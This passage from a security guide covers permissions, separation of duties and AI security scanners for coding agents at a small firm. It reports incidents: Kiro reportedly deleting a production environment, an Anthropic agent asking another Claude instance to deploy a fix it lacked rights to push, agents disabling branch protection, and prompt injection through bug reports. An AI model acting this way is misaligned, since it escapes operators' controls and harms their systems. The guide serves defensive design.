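The attacker reached an AI product through a weakness in an ordinary build service. The service had its own credential, but this didn't help because the credential could write to the repository. With a read-only credential, the attacker could only have read code that was already public. In a second bulletin, AWS (2025) advises customers to remove write permissions from such credentials unless they are absolutely necessary. It also suggests searching Git logs for unusual activity by the build service's credentials. That search is much easier if nobody else uses them, so a separate credential can help after an attack even if it didn't prevent one.

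The other incident is disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had been down for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's claims, which came from people familiar with the matter. They said Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. They also said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval.

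Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It also said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

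The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but their accounts of the permissions are compatible. The Decoder reports that Amazon told the Financial Times the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with those permissions could have caused the same outage. That is also a good reason to give the agent its own, narrower limits. If Kiro's account had been unable to delete production systems, and AWS had applied the intersection rule, the mistake in the engineer's role wouldn't have let Kiro delete them. An administrator would have had to make the same mistake in Kiro's account too.

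Nobody outside Amazon can settle the rest of the dispute from these accounts, because neither includes the logs. Amazon says that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but it doesn't say in its reply whether the engineer had changed that setting or approved the deletion.

### What separate accounts cost

A firm as small as Hanne's might object that separate accounts cost money and give thieves more credentials to steal. Separate accounts do add expense and work. GitLab offers service accounts on every plan, with limits on the free one, but composite identity requires a paid plan (Premium or Ultimate). An administrator setting it up for a custom agent has to configure some settings with code because they don't appear in GitLab's normal menus. Someone also has to close the account when the firm stops using the agent.

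Credentials for a separate account can still be stolen. According to ITPro's *An AWS CodeBuild vulnerability could've caused supply chain chaos*, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, obtained the credentials of an AWS automation account with administrator rights over several repositories, including private ones. The account was separate from any person's, but a criminal could still have used it to do serious damage. AWS (2026) says that it replaced credentials, checked its logs and found that nobody else had exploited the problem.

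The number of credentials matters less than what a thief can do with each one. A rough measure is the number of repositories a credential opens multiplied by the number of hours it works. If Joel lends the agent a token that can write to five repositories for 90 days, that is 5 × 90 × 24 = 10,800 repository-hours. If the agent instead completes 200 tasks in that time, each with a one-hour token for one repository, the total is 200 repository-hours. The firm issues 200 credentials instead of one, but each stolen token opens one repository for an hour at most.

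This calculation treats every repository as equally sensitive. An hour is also enough time to add malicious code. The calculation leaves out the authorization server, which is an attractive target because it issues everyone's tokens. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server doesn't check which program is making a request, a thief may be able to exchange one stolen token for others. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, which were problems for companies long before they used agents.

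Separate identities are still worth having for most firms, provided each has narrow permissions. They needn't be expensive at first. If the ticket firm uses Copilot, its coding agent already has an identity, and the security scanner just needs its own read-only token. Hanne can wait to build a custom delegation system until the firm has agents that work across several sensitive repositories.

### What an identity cannot establish

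Suppose a log shows that the coding agent changed the refund rules on Joel's behalf, using a valid token. Hanne can conclude that software with the agent's credential made the change using authority from Joel's account, but not that Joel decided to make it. He may have asked for something else before a hidden instruction redirected the agent, or someone else may have been using his laptop. An approval submitted through his account wouldn't prove that he made the decision either.

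Automations weaken the connection further. GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to the person who created the automation. If Joel sets up a nightly task in March, a pull request it opens in September will have his name on it, although he may not have thought about the task for months. Hanne can see from his name whom to ask, but he may know no more about that change than she does.

Whom to name as the author is partly a policy choice. In early 2025, GitLab described the Amazon Q service account as the primary author of its work and the person as the secondary author. GitLab has since reversed the two, reasoning that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing it yourself. That is a sensible basis for deciding who may not approve a change, but it doesn't show whether the person or the model chose a particular line of code.

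An identity also can't show whether a decision was good. The receipts page that let customers read strangers' receipts would have had the same flaw even if the agent had used its own account, a one-hour token and a signed commit. The signature would only have confirmed that the flawed code came from the agent.

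## Separating those who write, check and approve code

Someone other than the coding agent has to find the flaw in its receipts page, whatever identity the agent uses. Separation of duties, an idea much older than coding agents, requires a second party for any sensitive change.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends locks that need two keys, a principle it calls separation of privilege. Once the keys are separated, different programs, organisations or people can be responsible for them, and "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005).

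Clark and Wilson took their version from accounting. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), they described how companies split a purchase into steps, such as ordering goods, recording their arrival and authorising payment, and give the steps to different employees, so a thief needs an accomplice. Their most basic rule was that whoever creates or certifies a procedure for changing data may not run it on live data. Under this rule, whoever writes the ticket firm's refund code shouldn't also put it into production.

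NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) lists separation of duties as control AC-5. An organisation must document which duties need separating and then set access permissions to match. NIST adds that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit logs. Otherwise one person could grant themselves access and erase the evidence.

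The next control in the catalogue, AC-6, is least privilege, which allows people and programs only the access that their tasks require. Separation of duties instead limits which tasks one party may combine. Suppose the ticket firm hired one person to write, approve and release refund code. Least privilege would allow that person's account to do all three because the job requires it, but separation of duties would forbid giving one person all three tasks.

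### Who may do what

The table below applies both rules to the ticket firm. Hanne is the security engineer. The release service is the program that puts approved code on the servers, and the policy administrator is an account used only to change branch protection and similar rules.

| Role | Read code | Write a branch | Record a finding | Dismiss a finding | Approve | Deploy | Change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
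| Coding agent | Yes | Its own branch | No | No | No | No | No |
| Security scanner | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Security engineer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with a reason | Yes | No | No |
| Release service | Approved revision | No | No | No | No | Approved revision | No |
| Policy administrator | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Marta and Joel, the developers, can read code, write branches and approve each other's changes. They can't dismiss findings, deploy or change the rules.

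The coding agent can't dismiss findings or approve changes because it would be judging its own work. It can't record findings either, since a malicious bug report could trick it into hiding a real flaw among hundreds of invented ones. It could skip every check if it were allowed to deploy code, and remove the checks if it were allowed to change the rules, as some agents have done by switching off branch protection.

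Hanne can't keep the agent from deploying just by withholding one permission. A repository can contain workflows, which are files that make the platform run jobs automatically, and those jobs may have access to release credentials. An agent that can edit a workflow and get it to run may therefore be able to release code. By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor and runs no workflows on its changes until a person approves the run. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), administrators can now skip this approval to get test results sooner. The ticket firm could do this with much less risk if the jobs that run on branches had no release credentials.

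The scanner can't write to a branch, because it would then be checking its own fixes. It describes a proposed fix in the finding, and a developer or the coding agent applies it. It can't dismiss findings, because an instruction hidden in a code comment could cause it to ignore a flaw. It can't approve changes, because it looks only for vulnerabilities and doesn't check whether the change does what the customer needs. Its job never requires it to deploy code or change the rules.

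Hanne can dismiss findings and approve changes, so she doesn't write code. Otherwise she could add a flaw, dismiss the scanner's warning and approve the result. If she could also deploy, she could release a version that nobody else had seen. If she could also change the rules, she could lower the number of required approvals, merge a change and then restore the original number.

The release service can't write code, because if it could, customers might get something different from what Marta approved. In 2025, an attacker used the write access of Amazon's build service to put malicious code into a release. The release service also can't record or dismiss findings, approve changes or alter the rules, so someone who steals its credential can't use it to get a new change past the checks.

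The policy administrator's account can't do anything else because it could remove any of these restrictions. An attacker who took it over would still need another account to read, write, approve or deploy code, or to tamper with findings. Some platforms don't offer such a narrow account. On GitHub, an organisation's owners can also read and change its code, so the firm would need an alert for anything the administrator's account does besides managing these restrictions.

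### Keeping developer and security access apart

If the scanner reports that any signed-in customer can open a stranger's receipt, the agent that wrote the page could dismiss the finding as a false alarm because customers have to sign in first. They do, but signing in doesn't stop one customer from opening another's receipt. Joel might make the same mistake in good faith, because people tend to believe that something they have just written works. Hanne therefore decides whether to dismiss the finding and records her reason. GitLab (2026) describes a similar arrangement in its vulnerability report, which shows whether someone has resolved a finding or dismissed it with a reason.

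Developers' tools shouldn't inherit the scanner's access either. The scanner's findings include flaws the firm hasn't fixed yet, and that list would save an attacker a lot of work. Joel's coding agent reads bug reports from strangers. If it had also been able to read the list, the hidden instruction that leaked the refund rules could have leaked the list too. Joel still needs to know about the flaw he is fixing, so Hanne copies that one finding into his task.

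Security staff may also need AI models with fewer restrictions. General models often refuse to write an exploit, a working attack on a flaw, but a security engineer may need one to prove that the flaw is real. OpenAI gives vetted organisations this kind of access through its Daybreak programme. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the Blue tier is for internal defensive work, while the Red tier is for advanced work and requires separate approval. GPT-6 Cyber, a Red tier model, requires a further approval.

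Even after approval, Daybreak stays off until someone enables it. For programs that use OpenAI's API, an owner of the company's API organisation must enable it for a particular project, and a project owner can't do this alone. Each API key belongs to one project, so a key from the firm's ordinary coding project gives no Daybreak access. For staff who sign in with ChatGPT, an administrator enables it for particular roles, and anyone using Codex must also turn it on there.

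OpenAI suggests a test in which the user asks the model to build an exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular library for building web pages. With the right access, the model may build the exploit and check that it works. Without that access, the model may refuse and offer to write a program that detects the flaw.

At the ticket firm, the scanner's project would have Daybreak but not the coding agent's. If a malicious bug report contained instructions to write an attack, the coding agent's model would still apply its ordinary refusals. OpenAI tells customers to name the person who runs the first Daybreak task and the person who reviews it. It doesn't say they must be different people, but they should be. Separating the projects also wouldn't stop Hanne from pasting an exploit from the results into an issue, where the coding agent may read it.

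### Why the requester cannot approve

If Joel could approve a change he asked Copilot to write, it would have two names on it even though only one person had looked at it. In repositories that require approvals, GitHub lets Joel click "approve" but doesn't count his approval toward the required number, so Marta or Hanne has to approve the change. GitHub also prevents the person who created an automation from approving the pull requests it opens.

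GitHub describes this rule as applying to the person who asked for the pull request. Suppose Joel asks for one, and Marta, while reviewing it, tells Copilot to raise the refund limit. By default, Copilot adds the new commit to the same pull request. Marta would then be approving a change she requested, but GitHub doesn't mention excluding her as an approver. The firm should treat her as one of the writers and ask Hanne to approve.

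GitLab leaves more of this separation to the administrator. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, one setting stops the creator of a merge request from approving it, and another stops anyone who added commits to it. Under composite identity, GitLab opens the agent's merge request in Joel's name, so the first setting stops him from approving it too. GitLab says in its marketing that neither an agent nor the developer who prompted it can merge the agent's work without a designated approver, but this is true only if an administrator has set up the policy.

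Other automation can let users get around the rule. GitHub Actions, the service that runs workflows, can submit approvals, so a user could once use it to approve a change that no other person had reviewed. GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but initially kept counting those approvals by default to avoid breaking customers' existing workflows.

### An agent that asked another agent

Anthropic's incident-response agent did not have permission to deploy code, but it asked another Claude instance over Slack to push its fix, and a human review gate caught the attempt. When an alert goes off, this agent works out the cause, writes a report and sometimes drafts code for a fix. Clinton says that any fix has to go through a separate system of agents and human reviewers. He doesn't say whether the other instance had agreed or written any code before the gate caught the attempt.

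Neither agent needed a new permission for this, because the first could already post messages and the second could already write code. A permission table that considers one account at a time would miss the combination. Let `A(x)` be the set of actions that agent `x` can take with its own account, and suppose that agents `y` and `z` will act on its requests. Its real reach, `R(x)`, is everything in any of these sets:

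`R(x) = A(x) ∪ R(y) ∪ R(z)`

For Anthropic's agent, `A(x)` included only writing documents, posting messages and reading logs, but `R(x)` also included writing code. This is why Clinton counts access to other agents as access. Hanne should check the ticket firm's table in the same way. If the release service followed any deployment instruction in a comment, the coding agent could deploy by posting one, even though the table gives it no right to deploy.

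Anthropic lets its agents message each other, although blocking these messages would be one solution. Clinton says agents there now routinely communicate on Slack, and he recommends that they use the same channels as people. This at least makes their requests easier for staff to notice.

Another approach is a NIST addition to least privilege that guards against confused deputies by preventing chosen software from running with more privileges than its user. If the code-writing instance had applied this rule to the incident-response agent's request, it would have had no right to push the fix. This is difficult in practice because an ordinary Slack message doesn't include a token that proves what its sender is allowed to do. The firm still needs a gate in front of the action itself that neither agent can pass or remove.

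### Are two agents two parties?

Since September 2026, Copilot's code review feature has been able to approve pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), approval by Copilot is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. When enabled, it counts toward the required number of approvals, and GitHub mentions no exception for code that Copilot wrote. Joel might then ask Copilot for a change, get an approval from Copilot's reviewer and merge it without a second person seeing the code.

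Saltzer and Schroeder define a "principal" as the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. Two agents with separate accounts are two principals, so stealing one agent's credential doesn't give a thief the other's permissions. But a second agent protects the firm against the first agent's mistakes only if the two tend to make different mistakes.

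Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of flaws. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the overlap is larger. Let `p` be the share that each reviewer misses and `ρ` the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same flaws. The share that both miss is:

`p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)`

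If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 flaws, a single reviewer would miss 100. Adding an independent reviewer would reduce that to 10, but adding the correlated one would reduce it only to 55.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family barely count as separate parties, because they share their architecture, training data and reward signal. If so, the share of flaws that both miss would be close to the share that either misses alone. Recent measurements suggest the overlap is substantial but usually smaller than that.

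*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the experiment closest to code review. It planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. The reviews in the mixed pair found 56 and 64 errors individually, so they would have found about 96 together if they were independent. Song's counts imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the errors the two reviews found.

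The improvement from 64 to 85 doesn't prove that using a different model helps, because GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the code alone, Claude scored highest in a fresh session, although Song didn't test whether this was due to chance. All the material was in Korean, and nobody manually checked the program that matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

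Other studies find higher correlations on tasks less like code review. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on errors planted in astrophysics papers. The average correlation between two systems in which errors they detected was 0.39. If two reviewers with that correlation each missed 10% of flaws, both would miss about 4.5% of flaws.

Better models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. To estimate how many independent judges a group is worth, Hossain and colleagues use this formula, where `n` is the number of judges:

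`n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)`

For these three models, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges. Among all the leading models tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as among Google's Gemini models. So buying the reviewer from a different company may help less than it seems.

The correlation also depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three companies' models on forecasting questions, where one surprising event can make every forecast wrong. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on a set of 62 tasks. Hanne cannot tell from these figures how often the ticket firm's own agents will miss the same flaw.

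She could find out by planting known flaws in test branches, much as Anthropic tries to get malicious changes past its new AI reviewers. With 200 planted flaws and two agents that each miss 10% of them, she should expect both agents to miss about 2 flaws if their misses are independent, and about 11 if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Clinton claims that Anthropic's narrowly focused review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but he doesn't report such a test.

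Giving the reviewer different evidence may help more than giving it a different model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals. With independent sources of evidence, the figure was 22.9%. A second model that reads only the agent's code and tests for the receipts page might accept both. It would be more likely to catch the flaw if it also had a written rule that customers may open only their own receipts. A test that signs in as one customer and requests another's receipt would expose the flaw.

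Agents that tend to make the same mistakes can still be worth using together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. Combining the versions in threes and taking the majority result cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, even though the versions shared some faults. The ticket firm should therefore use a second agent as an extra check, but it shouldn't count that agent as the second party for the payment service.

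### What three people can manage

The firm's three employees are enough to cover the table's five roles because software fills three of them. Employees can switch between writing and approving changes, as long as nobody approves a change they wrote or requested. Marta can approve Joel's change in the morning and ask the agent to write one for her in the afternoon. If Hanne needs a new script, she asks Joel to write it and Marta approves it.

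Stricter rules quickly become impractical for a team this small. GitLab's feature request *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* proposes two human approvals for AI-written changes and one for human-written changes. Suppose each employee is away on 12% of working days, about 30 days a year, and their absences are unrelated. If Joel's changes need one approval, they wait only when Marta and Hanne are both away, which is 0.12 × 0.12, or about 1.4% of days. If they need two approvals, they wait whenever either is away, which is 1 − 0.88 × 0.88, or about 23% of days. The firm could reserve the two-approval rule for the payment service.

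The policy administrator is the hardest role to staff. Hanne has set the rules until now, so she could weaken a rule and then approve a change under it. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle, Hanne could know the account's password while Marta keeps the physical security key that the login also requires, so neither could change a rule alone. Joel could control the audit log storage, which would satisfy NIST's advice to separate access from auditing. Hanne could then read the logs but not delete them.

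This arrangement can't stop two employees from colluding. If Joel asks for a change that diverts refunds to his own card and Marta knowingly approves it, they have followed the approval rule. Hanne could still discover the theft from the logs, but Joel controls the firm's log storage, so she would need a copy that he can't delete.

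## When an AI finding should block a build or release

At the ticket firm, the security scanner can record a finding but can't dismiss it or fix the code. Hanne has to decide beforehand how an open finding affects a change. An advisory finding appears on the pull request, and Joel may merge anyway. A blocking finding holds the change until someone fixes the flaw, shows that the finding is wrong or grants an exception. Hanne should block on enough findings to keep flaws from reaching customers, but not so many that developers spend their days on false alarms and look for ways around the scanner.

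### From suspicion to tested fix

A scanner's report can combine several claims, such as that customers can open each other's receipts, that the flaw is critical and that three lines of code will fix it. Any of these claims could be wrong while the others are right, so each needs its own evidence.

| Stage | Claim about the receipts page | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | It may show one customer's receipt to another | The relevant code and a reason to doubt it |
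| Reproduced vulnerability | It does this, and it shouldn't | A test that signs in as one customer and opens another's receipt, plus the firm's rule that receipts are private |
| Severity judgement | The flaw is serious | Who can reach the page, what an attacker needs and what the receipts reveal |
| Tested fix | The new code closes the hole | The same test can no longer open the receipt, and customers can still open their own |

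The second row includes the firm's rule because a reproduction only shows what the program does, and someone still has to establish that the program shouldn't do it. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free tool and code library that billions of devices use to transfer data. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes a report he received in May on a scan of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team rejected three because they were limitations that curl's documentation already described.

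Severity labels mean different things in different projects. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, describes a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that uploads a file to it. The curl team rated it high instead of critical because the attack needs a file of roughly the right size and a particular arrangement of the computer's memory. Mozilla doesn't usually investigate whether an attack on its Firefox browser would work. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, it rates memory flaws as high from the type of crash alone and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit any of them. This saves time and avoids underrating a dangerous flaw, but one "high" flaw usually isn't enough to take over Firefox. Hanne should write down what "high" means at her firm before she uses that rating to block a build or release.

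### Codex Security step by step

Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, starts with a threat model, a short description of how a repository works and where it is exposed. According to OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, a useful threat model lists where untrusted data comes in, who may do what, and which data and actions are sensitive. Codex Security drafts the model from the code, and the team can edit it. Hanne would add that customers may open only their own receipts. If the draft wrongly stated that only staff could reach the page, the scanner might rank the flaw far too low.

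OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* says the first scan of a large repository may take several hours, after which the cloud version of Codex Security focuses on new commits. Codex Security can also review a single pull request, reading the changed lines together with related code. It can investigate alerts from other tools too, so the firm can keep its older scanners.

Codex Security then tries to reproduce likely vulnerabilities in an isolated environment, where a test attack can't harm the live service. OpenAI calls this step validation and says it is meant to reduce false positives. Validation isn't always possible, so each finding comes with a validation status as well as a severity. Hanne's gate should use both. OpenAI lets customers fail an automated check when a finding reaches a chosen severity, but it doesn't mention a similar setting for validation status, so Hanne's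 firm may have to add that condition itself.

When the team accepts a finding, Codex Security can propose a patch. If it can safely create a reliable regression test, it adds one that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. Otherwise, it records what remains unverified as a "proof gap" for the reviewer. An engineer then inspects the finding and the patch and decides whether to apply the patch.

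Scans on a developer's computer run with the developer's permissions and don't pause for approval, so OpenAI advises removing unrelated credentials first. Anyone who can see a pull request can also see the findings posted on it, so on a public repository, attackers could learn about a flaw before the firm has fixed it.

### How Claude Security compares

Claude Security, Anthropic's competing product, follows much the same order. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the product writes a threat model, scans the whole repository once and then scans new commits. The team can add facts the code doesn't show, such as who can reach a service and which risks the firm has accepted. Proposed fixes open in Claude Code for a person to review.

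The two companies differ mainly in how they describe validation. OpenAI describes trying to reproduce the flaw in isolation. Anthropic describes several stages in which Claude re-examines each finding to prove or disprove it, then assigns severity and confidence ratings. If re-examining means only rereading the code, the model may repeat its first mistake, and a high confidence rating is still the model's assessment of its own work. Hanne should ask for a test she can run, whichever product she buys.

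Anthropic says this process reduces false positives, but *Claude Security is now in public beta* gives no measured precision. A useful section in each report from its plugin for Claude Code lists which parts of the repository the scan examined and which it didn't, according to Anthropic.

### What OpenAI's counts leave out

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports on Codex Security's first few months. By June 2026, the cloud version had scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic process had judged over 500,000 to be fixed.

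These numbers show that customers use the product heavily, but not how often it is wrong. A scanner's false-positive rate is the share of sound changes that it wrongly flags, and its precision is the share of its findings that are correct. Readers can't calculate either because OpenAI hasn't published how many findings were wrong, or even how many there were in total. If the two groups of fixed findings don't overlap, they add up to about 570,000, which would be 95% of 600,000 findings but only 9.5% of six million.

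Knowing the total wouldn't be enough either. Teams leave some real flaws unfixed, and they sometimes change harmless code because a tool flagged it. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how the automatic process classifies a finding as fixed. A finding might disappear because a developer deleted the file for an unrelated reason. Fixed findings also don't show which flaws the scanner missed.

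### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if flaws are rare. Suppose the ticket firm makes 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain a vulnerability. The scanner catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980.

It catches 16 of the 20 flawed changes. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound ones. Hanne gets 65 alarms, and only 16 are real, so the precision is about 25%. In general, if `b` is the share of changes that are flawed, `s` the share of flawed changes that the scanner catches and `f` its false-positive rate:

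`precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)`

Suppose a validation step keeps, on average, 90% of the real alarms and removes 90% of the false ones.

| | Scanner alone | With validation |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 16 | 14.4 |
| False alarms | 49 | 4.9 |
| Precision | 25% | 75% |
| Flawed changes without an alarm | 4 | 5.6 |

Validation triples the precision but discards 1.6 real flaws that the scanner had found. A supplier that advertises fewer false alarms should therefore also report how many real flaws its filter removes.

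The same scanner would be much less precise on cleaner code. If only 2 of the 1,000 changes were flawed, its precision before validation would drop to about 3%. A supplier's precision figure from neglected code is therefore a poor guide to how the tool will perform on a carefully tested payment service.

### Evidence from Firefox and curl

The best evidence that requiring AI tools to reproduce bugs helps comes from Firefox. Mozilla had tried using older models, such as GPT-4, to read its code for vulnerabilities, but they produced too many false positives to use at scale. In 2026 it built a system in which an AI agent has to create a test case and run it. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 security bugs that Mozilla found this way with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

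Many of the Firefox bugs involved memory, and the agent had to prove those by triggering AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says the system is very reliable at filtering out false positives if it has a clearly defined success condition. Some false positives still got through. Mozilla doesn't report how many findings it rejected, so nobody can calculate the system's precision from its 271 successes.

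The receipts page wouldn't trigger AddressSanitizer because showing a stranger's receipt doesn't misuse memory, so Hanne has to supply the success condition herself. Anthropic tests such rules on its own software, and Clinton's example is "user A can never read user B's data".

The curl project has published the most useful figures on precision because its own team judged every claim. After the May scan, curl joined OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic runs for important open-source projects. The service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

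| Verdict of the curl team | May scan | November scan |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs, or completely wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Precision for vulnerabilities | 20% | 11% |
| Precision for problems of any kind | 40% | 91% |

In November, the scanner usually found a real problem but usually mislabeled it as a vulnerability. If those findings had blocked a release, the team would have spent most of its time on bugs that weren't security problems. A gate that blocked only serious findings would have worked better. It would have let all 45 through, because the scanner rated one medium and the rest low, and the team reduced the medium one to low.

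The fall from 20% to 11% doesn't show that Anthropic's tools got worse. Five findings are too few for a reliable percentage, because one success in five is compatible with a long-run precision of anywhere from about 4% to 62%. The curl project had also begun rejecting unlikely problems that it might once have called low-severity vulnerabilities, and years of testing have left fewer easy flaws to find in its code. Still, 80% of the November claims were ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% for reports earlier in the year.

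Stenberg says that invented reports have almost disappeared since the spring and that AI tools find far more flaws than older scanners did. He doesn't conclude that projects should ignore AI scanners. OSS Scanner also found the upload flaw that the team rated high, two months before it sent the 45 mostly trivial claims.

Anthropic's evidence about its own code reviews is weaker. Clinton reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% as the company came to trust its agents' findings. It gained this trust by requiring the agents to write a proof that each finding was valid. The figures don't show how many of the comments are correct, and Clinton doesn't say whether a proof must include a runnable test.

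### Setting the gates

Hanne can derive her rules from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let `p` be the chance that a finding is real, `L` the average loss if that flaw reaches customers and `D` the cost of stopping a sound change. The firm has to fix a real flaw sooner or later, so the cost of fixing it is the same either way. Blocking is worthwhile when:

`p × L > (1 − p) × D`, which is the same as `p > D / (D + L)`

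Suppose a false alarm costs £200 in staff time. A serious flaw in the payment service costs £10,000 on average, so a finding there should block if it has more than a 2% chance of being real. Even the scanner's unvalidated findings should block there, because they have a 25% chance of being real. A flaw in the page that lists past concerts costs only £100 on average, which raises the threshold to 67%, so only validated findings, which have a 75% chance of being real, should block.

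At the same costs, validation can lose more money than it saves. In the example with 1,000 changes, it removes 44.1 false alarms, which saves £8,820, but it also discards 1.6 real flaws. Those would cost £16,000 if all the flaws were serious ones in the payment service, but £160 if they were on the concert page. Discarding unreproduced findings is worthwhile only if a missed flaw costs less than about 28 times as much as a false alarm. For the payment service, a person should review those findings before the release.

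This calculation assumes that Hanne judges the forty-ninth false alarm as carefully as the first. If the extra alarms tired her so much that she dismissed two of the 16 real flaws, she would miss more of them than validation does. So the firm should have a person review unreproduced findings only where a mistake would be very expensive.

A block also costs different amounts at different points. At the merge, it stops one change while the author still remembers it. At the release, it can hold up everyone else's work too, including other security fixes, but it is the last chance to protect customers. The ticket firm could use these rules, where "serious" means high or critical under Hanne's definitions:

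| Finding | At the merge | At the release |
|---|---|---|
| Not reproduced, outside the payment service | Advises | Advises |
| Not reproduced, but serious if true, in the payment service | Advises | Blocks until Hanne has examined it |
| Reproduced, not serious | Advises and opens an issue | Advises |
| Reproduced, serious and new in this version | Blocks | Blocks |
| Reproduced and serious, but already in production | Advises | Advises, and the fix gets priority |

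The last row is lenient because, when customers already have the flaw, stopping the next release leaves them with it and may delay its fix. When the curl team learned of the upload flaw on 15 September, it confirmed the report within hours and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six, while keeping to its normal procedures. It released the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

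A new scanner shouldn't block anything at first, because Hanne doesn't know its `p` on her code. Anthropic starts new AI reviewers in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where people have to approve the reviewers' comments until they trust the reviewers. Hanne could do the same for a few months and record whether each finding was right.

### Exceptions and their expiry

Sometimes the firm will want to release a change despite a blocking finding. Suppose tickets for a big tour go on sale on Friday, and the new version keeps the payment service from failing under heavy demand. On Thursday, the scanner reproduces a serious flaw in the new version. Hanne can't honestly dismiss the finding, because it is true, but she can grant an exception, which accepts the risk for a limited time.

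GitLab can hold any merge with unresolved critical findings until a named approver signs off. At the ticket firm, that approver is Hanne. Marta could grant a one-day exception when Hanne is away, unless Marta herself wrote or requested the change. The record of the exception should contain the finding, the commit ID, the reason, any temporary protection and the expiry date. Tying the exception to one commit prevents Joel from using it for a later version with a worse flaw.

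Hanne can also estimate how long an exception should last. Suppose a flaw would cost £10,000 over the 100 days it would normally stay in production before someone fixed it, an average of £100 a day. If missing Friday's sale would cost £1,400, an exception is worth having for 14 days at most. These figures are guesses, but an end date based on them is better than none. Switching off the vulnerable feature during the sale might reduce the daily cost and justify a longer exception.

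When the 14-day exception expires, the flawed version is already in use, and the gate can only block the next one. The exception therefore needs to name a person who will release a fix, switch off the feature or return to the previous version by the expiry date.

New information should end an exception early. Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby. Attackers can do this too. If a similar flaw in another company's software becomes public, Hanne should assume that hers has become easier to find.

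### When results change between runs

GitLab warns that an AI review may return different findings each time it runs on the same code. Scanners with fixed rules don't have this problem. If an AI review can block a build or release, a developer can rerun it until it passes. If the review catches a flawed change 80% of the time and each run is independent, the chance that at least one of three runs misses the flaw is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

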